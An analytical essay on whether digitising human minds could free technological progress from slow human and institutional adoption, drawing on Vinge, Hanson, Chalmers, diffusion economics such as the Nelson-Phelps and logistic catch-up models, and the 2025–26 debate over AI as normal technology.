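# Would digitising human minds free technological progress from the pace of human adoption?

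## The question, its history and the ideas it rests on

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology that would turn a human mind into software. Its advocates often present it as a way to outlive the body, but it is also part of an argument about the pace of technological progress. New technology changes little until people understand it, adopt it and build it into their work, which they do slowly. Some futurists think this slowness holds technology back, and that if people merged with their machines or became software, progress could accelerate into a "singularity". They use the word to mean change so fast and deep that old ways of understanding the world would stop working.

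The argument has three premises.

1. The speed at which people can understand, adopt and integrate new tools limits technological acceleration.
2. Joining human minds to machines, or turning them into software, would remove that limit.
3. Progress without that limit would amount to a singularity.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Slow adoption might delay the benefits of inventions without slowing invention itself. A digital mind might learn to use a new tool in seconds but still have to wait a year for a factory. Growth could also be faster than ever before without deserving so dramatic a name.

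More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, came close to debating the argument in this form. Max More, a philosopher who helped to found the transhumanist movement, complained that forecasters rarely allow for the lag between technology and practice. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies finally reorganised around the machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that humans would enhance themselves "through intimate connection with technology" and so become able to follow changes that would defeat them today. That answers only part of the complaint, since it concerns what a person can comprehend, and companies like those in More's example can be slow to change even when everyone in them understands the new machine.

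### Technology that exists and technology in use

*Frontier technology* is the best methods and devices that anyone has invented, whether or not anyone uses them. If a software company writes a program that lets patients book their own dental appointments, online booking becomes part of frontier technology. At a dental practice where the receptionist still writes names in a paper diary, the diary is the *technology in use*.

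*Adoption* happens when the owner of the practice decides to switch and patients start booking online. The practice's *adoption lag* is the time between the program's invention and that day. *Diffusion* is the spread of such decisions across all dental practices over years. *Integration* is the work that remains after the switch. The receptionist has to learn a different job, the dentist has to decide how many slots to keep free for emergencies, and somebody has to ring the patients who have no internet. Until the staff have done this work, the practice may gain very little from the program it has paid for.

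The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar scheme to artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, and both from adoption and diffusion. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they attribute the delay on the users' side partly to individuals learning and changing their habits, and partly to changes in organisations and laws. They regard these organisational and legal changes, which often require many people to act together, as much less predictable. They argue that better technology will not remove these barriers.

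They offer this as a worldview more than a proven thesis, and their subject is AI, not uploading. Still, the division matters a good deal for the argument about digital minds. A brain implant or an upload would change what happens in one person's mind, but it is much less clear how either would help an institution such as a licensing board.

### Linking a brain and copying a brain

A *brain-computer interface* is a device that passes signals directly between a living brain and a computer. The brain stays in place and keeps working at its own pace. *Whole brain emulation* is a more drastic proposal to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer, so that the model behaves as the brain would. The running software mind is called an *upload*. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that people would end up with emulation, because in the long run anyone who wants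 to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological core entirely.

Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons one at a time, learn to imitate them and then take their place, until no biological neuron is left. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact but need a scanner far finer than any that exists.

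The most developed research programme would destroy the brain in order to copy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would first record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image every section and trace which neurons connect to which. They would then build a computer model from the wiring diagram, tune it until its activity matched the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In 2025, no method could record every spike of nearly every neuron in any organism's brain.

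Uploading requires different knowledge from the usual approach to artificial intelligence. In the classic explanation, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared it to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can do this without understanding how the program works, provided they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Scientists would need a good enough model of how each unit responds to its neighbours, and a complete map of the units and their connections. The assembled model should then act like the original brain, even if they did not understand how the brain as a whole produces a thought.

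The makers of an upload could do without a theory of intelligence, but they would still need a great deal of biology, because the low-level model has to include everything that matters. Hanson expected early attempts to fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. Three decades later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary level of detail as an open question, and the model might have to include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and signalling chemicals.

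The designers of an AI have to give it abilities and goals, whereas an upload would inherit them from a particular person. An upload of a bridge engineer would know how to design bridges from the start and would care about whatever the engineer cared about. If the engineer disliked learning new software, the upload presumably would too. Because a faithful copy keeps human limits, any gain in the speed of adoption would have to come from what can be done with a mind once it is software. Hanson's account of upload workers, for example, relies on running them faster and copying them.

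### Why behaviour is enough for the economic argument

Engineers contribute to technology through their designs, decisions, repairs and advice. An upload that did this work equally well would contribute as much, whether or not it had any inner experience. Hanson therefore set the question of experience aside. He wrote that some people will doubt that a brain model feels anything, but that the model must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original.

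"Behaves like the person" is a demanding standard, though. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

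The distinction matters here because the argument about progress concerns new tools. A copy that matched the engineer only on familiar tasks would not show how fast a digital society could take up unfamiliar ones. The economic argument depends on a copy that learns, misjudges and changes its mind in new situations roughly as the person would have. Reproducing the causes inside the brain is a means to that behaviour, and perhaps the only reliable one.

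Chalmers splits the personal side of uploading into two questions: will the upload be conscious, and will it be me?

Philosophers disagree about what can be conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists and supports their view with a thought experiment about gradual uploading. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with perfect substitutes, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. The person's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that it would vanish suddenly, because one tiny component would have to make all the difference. If it faded, there would be people with badly degraded experience who sincerely insisted that nothing had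 changed. He therefore finds it most plausible that consciousness remains throughout. The argument assumes that perfect substitutes are possible, and Chalmers grants that they would not be if neurons did something no computer can calculate.

The same reasoning does not settle the harder question of whether an upload would be the same person as the original. A molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as the original, but would still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a nondestructive upload of himself, which leaves both the biological original, BioDave, and a digital version, DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is the real Dave. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could make DigiDave the original. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely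 continuous with them, but this makes survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic but would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure.

A forecast of technological progress can leave both questions open, but some people must volunteer to be scanned, and those who believe the scan would kill them will refuse. Hanson thought that some would go ahead even if it destroyed their original brains. If the pessimists about identity are right, the people who were scanned in order to keep up would not be among the uploads. That would be terrible for them, but the forecast would not change, because the society of uploads might still adopt new technology very quickly.

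### The debate from 1993 to 1998

The word "singularity" predates the modern debate. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay that began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that progress would then speed up beyond any hope of control. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

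Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and surpass human minds
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge's list does not include copying a brain into a computer. The interface route comes closest to merging people with machines, and Vinge thought it likely to be much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He was cautious about the hardware, but direct links into the brain seemed feasible to him at low rates, and even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a vast web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding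 a new channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder.

The premise about slow adoption appears in the essay as an aside. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed," meaning that inventions would accumulate faster than people could use them. He gave no evidence for this. He also described a separate limit on humans' ability to design technology. If nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, hardware would level off and progress would end. The two limits are easy to confuse, but a population could adopt every new device within a week and still be unable to invent the next one.

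Vinge also had doubts about speed alone. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a speeded-up dog's mind would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience. An upload would, at least at first, be superhuman only in this weak sense.

Hanson's essay on uploads followed in 1994. He considered what would happen if computers matched the brain's power, and scientists learned to model the brain's small parts, before anyone worked out how to write a human-level mind from scratch. Unlike Vinge, Hanson focused on wages, loans and population, and assumed that uploads would remain recognisably human.

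The two lines of thought met in 1998. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. In *Singularity*, a message to the open discussion that followed, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring kinds of progress less understandable than those of the past. Neither claim addressed adoption, and several critics focused on that omission. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford held that some "resistive term" always slows a runaway process. Max More argued that even a superintelligence would have to work largely at the pace of existing organisations. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, asked whether new technology would spread through society as fast as it appeared.

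Vinge answered Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. On this view, fast adopters can go ahead without waiting for slow ones. His reply to Sandberg was bolder. He wrote that countries with large investments in old equipment had been reluctant to scrap it in the past, but he believed an age of "throw-away" infrastructure was beginning. New technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that even the owners of expensive old systems would have to adopt them. Vinge presented this as an intuition about the next thirty years and gave no figures. Most of those years have now passed, and in that time economists have measured how long adoption takes.

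## How slowly people and organisations adopt new technology

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tracked 15 technologies, including steamships, tractors and personal computers, across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries began using a technology 45 years after it was invented.

Nobody recorded when each country first used technologies such as the tractor, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the dates from figures on later use. In their model, use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, along a curve of roughly the same shape in every country. The curve is shifted to the right if a country starts late, and it is lower if the country never adopts the technology widely. By fitting the curve to each country's figures, they could distinguish late adoption from limited adoption. The 45 years is therefore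 an estimate, and it depends on the assumption that use grows in much the same way in every country.

Lags varied widely around that average. The lag was more than a century for steamships and motor ships but less than twenty years for personal computers, and in general countries adopted newer technologies faster. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted a technology, but falling further behind in how much they used it afterwards. For example, a country might get its first tractors soon after its neighbours and still plough most of its fields with oxen fifty years later.

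These results give the first premise only partial support. Adoption has been slow, but something other than the speed of the human brain must explain most of the variation in how slow it was, because the people who waited a century for steamships had the same kind of brain as those who waited fifteen years for computers. Better schooling and communications may have helped the later group learn about new things sooner, and the brain may still set a minimum lag that no country has reached.

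### The steps between an invention and its payoff

Suppose a hospital is considering software that warns staff when a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Several things have to happen before any patient benefits.

| Step | In the hospital | Does human learning speed set the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the tool | A doctor reads about the program | Partly, but somebody also has to be looking |
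| Learning it | Nurses find out which warnings to trust | Mostly, though they need real cases to learn from |
| Buying what it needs | Managers find the money for software and bedside monitors | Hardly at all; budgets and suppliers set the pace |
| Redesigning work | Staff settle who answers a warning at three in the morning, and try it out | Partly; planning is thinking, but a trial takes weeks of ordinary nights |
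| Getting approval | A regulator checks that the program is safe | Partly; officials could read faster, but a trial has to wait for patients to fall ill |
| Waiting for partners | The laboratory agrees to return blood tests sooner | Only through the laboratory's own staff, whom the hospital cannot hurry |

Economists call a slow step a *bottleneck* if it holds back the whole process however fast the other steps become. If a regulator takes two years to approve a program and a hospital takes two weeks to train its nurses, nurses who could learn the program in an afternoon would bring the benefits forward by two weeks at most. The benefits might come no sooner if the hospital trains the nurses while it waits for approval.

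The steps also affect one another. Epic, a medical software company, sold a program for predicting sepsis that had seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so in the test data the program was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

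A quicker or less hurried engineer might have caught that mistake at a desk, so faster thinking could shorten the approval step by removing errors before a trial begins. The trial itself would still take as long as before, because nobody can observe how tired nurses respond to their fortieth false alarm of the week until it happens.

### Electric motors in American factories

The economist Paul David wrote the best-known study of slow integration, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not pass half until the early 1920s.

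A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often kept the shafts and belts and just replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. The machines no longer had to stand in line with a shaft, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the others. Workers in the redesigned factories had more autonomy, and owners had to change how they hired and trained them.

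David found that productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. Growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of that acceleration. This is a correlation across industries, and much else changed in American factories after the First World War, but the timing fits the redesign explanation well.

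Ignorance explains only some of the forty-year wait. Engineers were already debating the merits of giving each machine its own motor around 1900. But many owners had sound steam engines and multi-storey mills, and scrapping them would have cost more than the new motors saved. Fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, electrified earlier. Even an owner who understood electricity perfectly would often have decided to wait.

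Other parts of the delay did involve learning. Nobody knew at first how best to run the new kind of factory, so managers in many industries had to experiment and learn from watching production over months and years rather than from a manual.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business had grown by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. Over the next two decades, as companies filled their offices with computers, it grew at roughly half that rate. Economists called this the *productivity paradox*. Growth then returned to about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004.

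Max More argued that companies had taken decades to reorganise around computers, and data on individual firms support this. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, computers earned about the return a firm would expect from any ordinary investment, but their contribution to productivity was up to five times as large over five to seven years. They concluded that firms were also making large, slow investments in new ways of working, which paid off later.

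Brynjolfsson later turned this idea into a general model with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Measured productivity is output divided by the labour and capital used to produce it. Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. When a new technology arrives, ten of them stop production work for a year to redesign the process. The firm pays the same wages but makes 90 units, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year everyone returns to production, and the better process yields 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although it is only 10% higher than at the start. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

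In the first year, statisticians understate what the firm achieved because they count the 90 units it made but not the new process it developed. Later they overstate its progress because they credit the extra output to rising productivity, when some of it is the return on that uncounted investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the uncounted investment that went with computer hardware and software in the United States. Including it put the level of productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure.

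In the J-curve model, part of the productivity paradox is an accounting problem, because companies were building something valuable all along, though they still had to wait for the returns. But the J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing technology, because slow successes and failures both begin with a flat stretch. Late reorganisation also does not easily explain why American productivity growth dropped again after 2004, to about 1.3% a year. The comparison of firms over different periods is better evidence than the national figures, because it links the delayed gains to the companies that bought the computers.

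### AI as a live test

Artificial intelligence is a useful case for studying how slowly people and organisations adopt new technology, because its makers can send a new version to most of their customers at once. Any delay after that must come from the customers.

In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking a large sample of firms about their recent use of AI. At first, 3.7% had used it within the past fortnight to make their products or provide their services. By late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, so later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the beginning of October 2026, according to a series the consultancy Kent Applied compiled for *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.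 If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029. That would be much faster than electric motors spread, but the survey can count a business as a user even if it has only asked a chatbot to word one email.

Large firms are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charts the same survey by size of business, averaging six rounds up to October 2026. He reports that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

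*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a much higher figure than the Census survey. They questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of the firms were actively using AI. The Census sample includes many tiny businesses, which probably explains some of the gap, and the two surveys also asked different questions.

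Many people use AI, but for only a small share of their working time. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. An older survey of the general public found the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request), yet it took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In everyday life the change was still small in September 2026. Lambert (2026), who works on AI, described most people's contact with AI products as marginal or simply confusing in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*

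The effect on firms' productivity has been small so far. About nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. These answers are impressions, and a manager could easily miss a gain of about 1%. The answers are consistent with the dip of a J-curve, but would be equally consistent with AI turning out to be of little use to most firms. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by following the same firms for several more years, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt did with computers.

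Better product design can sometimes speed up adoption without the better brains that futurists propose. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, for nearly a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that use rose dramatically after the company released GPT-5, which chose between quick and slow models automatically. The users had learned nothing new, but the designers had removed the need to choose a model, a step that most people never took.

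### The dispute over AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest recent case that the pace of human and institutional change limits how fast technology spreads. Much of their evidence concerns organisations. For an earlier project, they listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting how likely a defendant is to reoffend or a child is to be mistreated. Most of these systems still rely on regression, a simple method many decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail. They expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

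They also argue that developers can learn some things only by putting a product to use. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed them onto harder roads, where they collected better data. That took more than two decades because developers could not safely put bad cars on the road to learn from their crashes. In offices, often nobody has written down how the work gets done, so developers may have to learn it again in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

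The guide adds that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier technology has already made the easy parts fast, and the parts that are still slow are usually held back by regulation or some other outside constraint. Competition can also cancel the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case may end no sooner.

Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends on the measure. 40% of American adults had used generative AI two years after its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, and their buyers probably used them for more than a few minutes a week. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may well be spreading more slowly if the comparison includes hours of use.

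Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has some basis. In the 1990s a family had to save up for a computer, and by the time they had a dial-up connection they had usually tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. Each new AI tool becomes available to everyone on the same day, so people keep having to decide whether to use one before they have had any practice with it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think other parts of the process are the slow ones.

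Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the main objection to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue from April 2025. Cotra accepted that AI would take a long time to change every job, because the most cautious adopters in fields such as medicine and law would delay the last changes. But she asked where the first explosive consequences would appear. A criminal with a harmful use for AI does not wait for a regulator. More importantly for the pace of progress, an AI company can use its own systems to speed up its research, while putting only enough effort into public products to keep its investors interested.

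Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He would reconsider if skills that an AI learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks, or if a reliable general-purpose assistant appeared within a year or two. He would also take it as very strong evidence against his view if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

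Cotra does not dispute the adoption figures but questions their relevance. If a few laboratories do most of the inventing, how quickly the average firm adopts technology may have little effect on how fast they invent. The 45-year average is for countries, whereas a laboratory that builds a tool for its own researchers can start using it the same day.

In 2026, frontier technology pulled away from technology in use, as Cotra had feared, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, better models did not bring a matching rush of adoption. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for the leading model was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra (2026) admitted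 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. In the eleven months to October, the share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who once disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive now disagree about how long it would take to transform the physical world. Cotra asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fastest view, AI would need only months or even days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. Cotra suspects that sceptics expect only a modest speed-up, or none.

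In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now says the framework holds unless there is a future break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. He and Kapoor had already conceded in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if that happened. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

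By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree with a frequent reply to grand claims about AI and medicine, that the bottleneck is years of clinical trials rather than drug discovery. They then ask whether testing could be made faster, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations, and how regulators might work differently. If such reforms succeeded, adoption would speed up with no change to anyone's brain. That would count against the futurists who think changing the brain is the only way to lift the limit, and against anyone who treats the present delays as permanent.

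### Vinge's prediction of forced adoption

Vinge's prediction of forced adoption covered about thirty years, and 28 of them have passed. He was right that installation would become easy, at least for software. When a company releases a new AI model, hundreds of millions of people can start using it without buying a machine or waiting for an engineer. The buying step, which slowed the adoption of the personal computer and the electric factory, has almost disappeared for them. The remaining steps are the ones Vinge left out, and most of the executives who have a chatbot have made little progress on them.

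Vinge also guessed that the gap between rich and poor countries would matter less, and that advanced and backward places might end up side by side, perhaps even on neighbouring city blocks. Comin and Mestieri's results support half of this. New technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the difference between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has grown.

The claim that owners would be *forced* to adopt has fared worse so far, though it has some merit. In the dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan said that running a company without internet access would be absurd today, and that he expects the same to become true of AI. Competition can eventually force firms to adopt a technology, but only when the firms that use it gain enough to hurt those that don't. In 2026 most executives could not see any gain from AI.

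Some organisations have no competitors to take their customers if they modernise slowly. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the enormous cost of failing to modernise has been clear for some time. Airlines frustrated by the delays cannot switch to another provider. Controllers could surely learn a better system, but first somebody has to pay for it, certify it and bring it into service while planes are still flying.

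## Does slow adoption reduce the rate of progress or only delay its use?

An air traffic system that is always forty years behind the best equipment can still improve as fast as the equipment does. Its controllers would get the radar of 1985 in 2025 and the radar of 1986 in 2026. Passengers would be much worse off because of the delay, but the system would improve each year by as much as the best equipment had forty years earlier.

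The claim that adoption limits progress can mean either that people benefit from each invention later or that improvements come at a slower rate. The argument for digitising minds depends on the second meaning. If slow adoption only delays the benefits, removing the delay would bring one large gain, and progress would then continue at its old pace.

### A model of catching up

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps built the standard model of this problem after looking at American farmers. Better educated farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), they suggested that these farmers understood farm journals better and were better at telling promising ideas from bad ones. A less educated farmer was prudent to wait until a friend had succeeded with the new method. They conceded that some educated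 farmers may have adopted innovations early simply because they came from prosperous farming families.

Their first model had a fixed adoption lag, as in the air traffic example, which became shorter as people became better educated. They were not satisfied with it, because the lag stayed the same however profitable the unused inventions were. In their second model, users close a constant fraction of the gap each year. Call the level of frontier technology T, the level of technology in use A, and the fraction c:

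yearly increase in A = c × (T − A)

Education raises c. The frontier grows at a constant rate g, whatever the users do.

Suppose technology in use stands at 100, the frontier stands at 140 and c is 5% a year. The gap is 40, so users gain 2, which is growth of 2%. If the frontier is also growing at 2%, the two levels and the gap between them all grow in proportion, and the ratio of A to T never changes. In general, A keeps pace with the frontier when c(T − A) = gA, which rearranges to:

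A/T = c/(c + g)

The economy moves towards this ratio from any starting point. If users are closer to the frontier than the formula implies, they have less to catch up on, so A grows more slowly than T and the gap widens.

If people close 5% of the gap between technology in use (A) and the frontier (T) each year, and the frontier grows at 2%, then c is 5%, g is 2%, and technology in use settles at 5/7 of the frontier, or 71%. The frontier was at that level about 17 years earlier. If g is 50% instead, technology in use settles at only 9% of the frontier, but it is just about five years behind because the frontier grows so much each year. (These are continuous rates, so 50% means that the frontier grows by about 65% over a full year.) Technology in use also grows at 50%. For example, if A is 100 and T is 1,100, the gap is 1,000, and closing 5% of it adds 50, which is 50% of A.

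If frontier growth suddenly jumped from 2% to 50%, technology in use would still be growing at 2% on the first day. Its growth rate would reach about 6% after one year, 33% after five and 48% after ten.

In this model, slow adoption does not reduce the long-run rate of progress. If the frontier grows at 2%, raising c from 5% to 50% would lift technology in use from 71% of the frontier to 96%. That is an improvement of about a third, but growth would then return to 2%.

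Nelson and Phelps found, in the futurists' favour, that education is more valuable when the frontier moves faster, because a quick learner has more to learn. If the frontier grows at 2%, people who raise c by a tenth end up with technology about 2.7% better than they would otherwise have. If it grows at 50%, the gain is 9%. If invention accelerated, people would have a growing incentive to speed up their own learning, through schooling or some more drastic method.

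### When distance makes adoption harder

It is hard to believe that an organisation working at a tenth of the frontier level could absorb improvements worth half its current technology every year. The economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel therefore compared the Nelson-Phelps model with an alternative. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, allowed for a *logistic* pattern of diffusion, in which a large gap makes catching up harder. If the user's own inventions are set aside, the equation is:

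growth rate of A = c × (1 − A/T)

The term in brackets is at most 1, so technology in use can never grow faster than c. It settles at a fraction 1 − g/c of the frontier if g is below c, and keeps falling further behind if g is above c.

| Growth of the frontier | Nelson-Phelps model, c = 5% | Logistic model, c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 71% of the frontier, 17 years behind | 60% of the frontier, 26 years behind |
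| 4% a year | 56% of the frontier, 15 years behind | 20% of the frontier, 40 years behind |
| 50% a year | 9% of the frontier, 5 years behind | Use grows at 5% at most, and the gap widens without end |

The two models give similar results at past growth rates but very different ones at the rates futurists discuss. Suppose the frontier had been growing at 2% and its growth rate then jumped to 50%. Over the next ten years, the frontier would improve nearly 150-fold. Technology in use would improve about 19-fold in the Nelson-Phelps model, but by little more than half in the logistic one.

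The right model depends on whether people can jump straight to the newest technology. A village that never had telephone lines can go directly to mobile phones and lose nothing by it. But a hospital that keeps its records on paper has to digitise them before it can use software that predicts sepsis. Benhabib and Spiegel mention two further obstacles. The newest technology may not suit a place with little machinery and few skilled workers, and people learn partly from other adopters, who are scarce at first.

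In a draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) tested the two patterns on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using the United States to represent the frontier. Their more general equation includes a number s, which is −1 in the Nelson-Phelps model and 1 in the logistic model. If s is positive, a country can fall behind for ever. Their main estimate of s was 2.3, with a standard error of 1.4, which favours the logistic pattern but not by a wide margin. When they replaced each country's schooling in 1960 with its average over the period, the estimate was close to 1, but they could no longer rule out zero at the usual levels of confidence.

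They also calculated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for the country to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, whereas most of the full sample gained ground. The five exceptions included India, Indonesia and Botswana. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Niger, Mozambique and Nepal were still below it.

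This is weaker support than it sounds. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same countries whose outcomes it was meant to predict, and they did not present the count as a formal test. Productivity fell in eight of the 22 countries. Slow adoption cannot cause a fall in either model, so those countries must have had other problems, such as the civil war in Mozambique. American productivity also grew by only about 1.5% a year in these data, and nobody has observed how users respond to a frontier that grows at 50% a year.

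### Why only the ratio matters

In both models, the relative gap depends only on g divided by c. In the Nelson-Phelps model, the frontier is ahead of technology in use by g/c, which is 2/5, or 40%, in the first example. If both rates were ten times higher, with invention at 20% and c at 50%, the lag would fall from 17 years to less than two, and both the frontier and the technology in use would improve ten times as fast. The frontier would still be 40% ahead, so people would still be working with technology at 71% of the frontier level.

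A change that speeds up invention and adoption equally therefore leaves the gap as it was. People who enhance themselves to keep up would narrow the gap only if the enhancement helped users more than inventors. Even then, faster adoption raises the long-run growth of technology in use only under the logistic pattern, and only when invention has outpaced adoption. In that case, technology in use grows at a rate close to c, and doubling c doubles that rate until it matches the frontier's.

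Neither g nor c is constant in practice. *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021) presents a model in which firms choose whether to innovate, adopt or keep what they have. Innovation widens the gap between leading and lagging firms, while adoption narrows it. A related result in Benhabib and Spiegel's draft is that the further behind a country is, the more its skilled people can achieve by copying rather than inventing. A large stock of unused inventions could thus draw talented people away from research, which would narrow the gap between invention and use partly by slowing progress at the frontier.

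### How slow use can hold back invention

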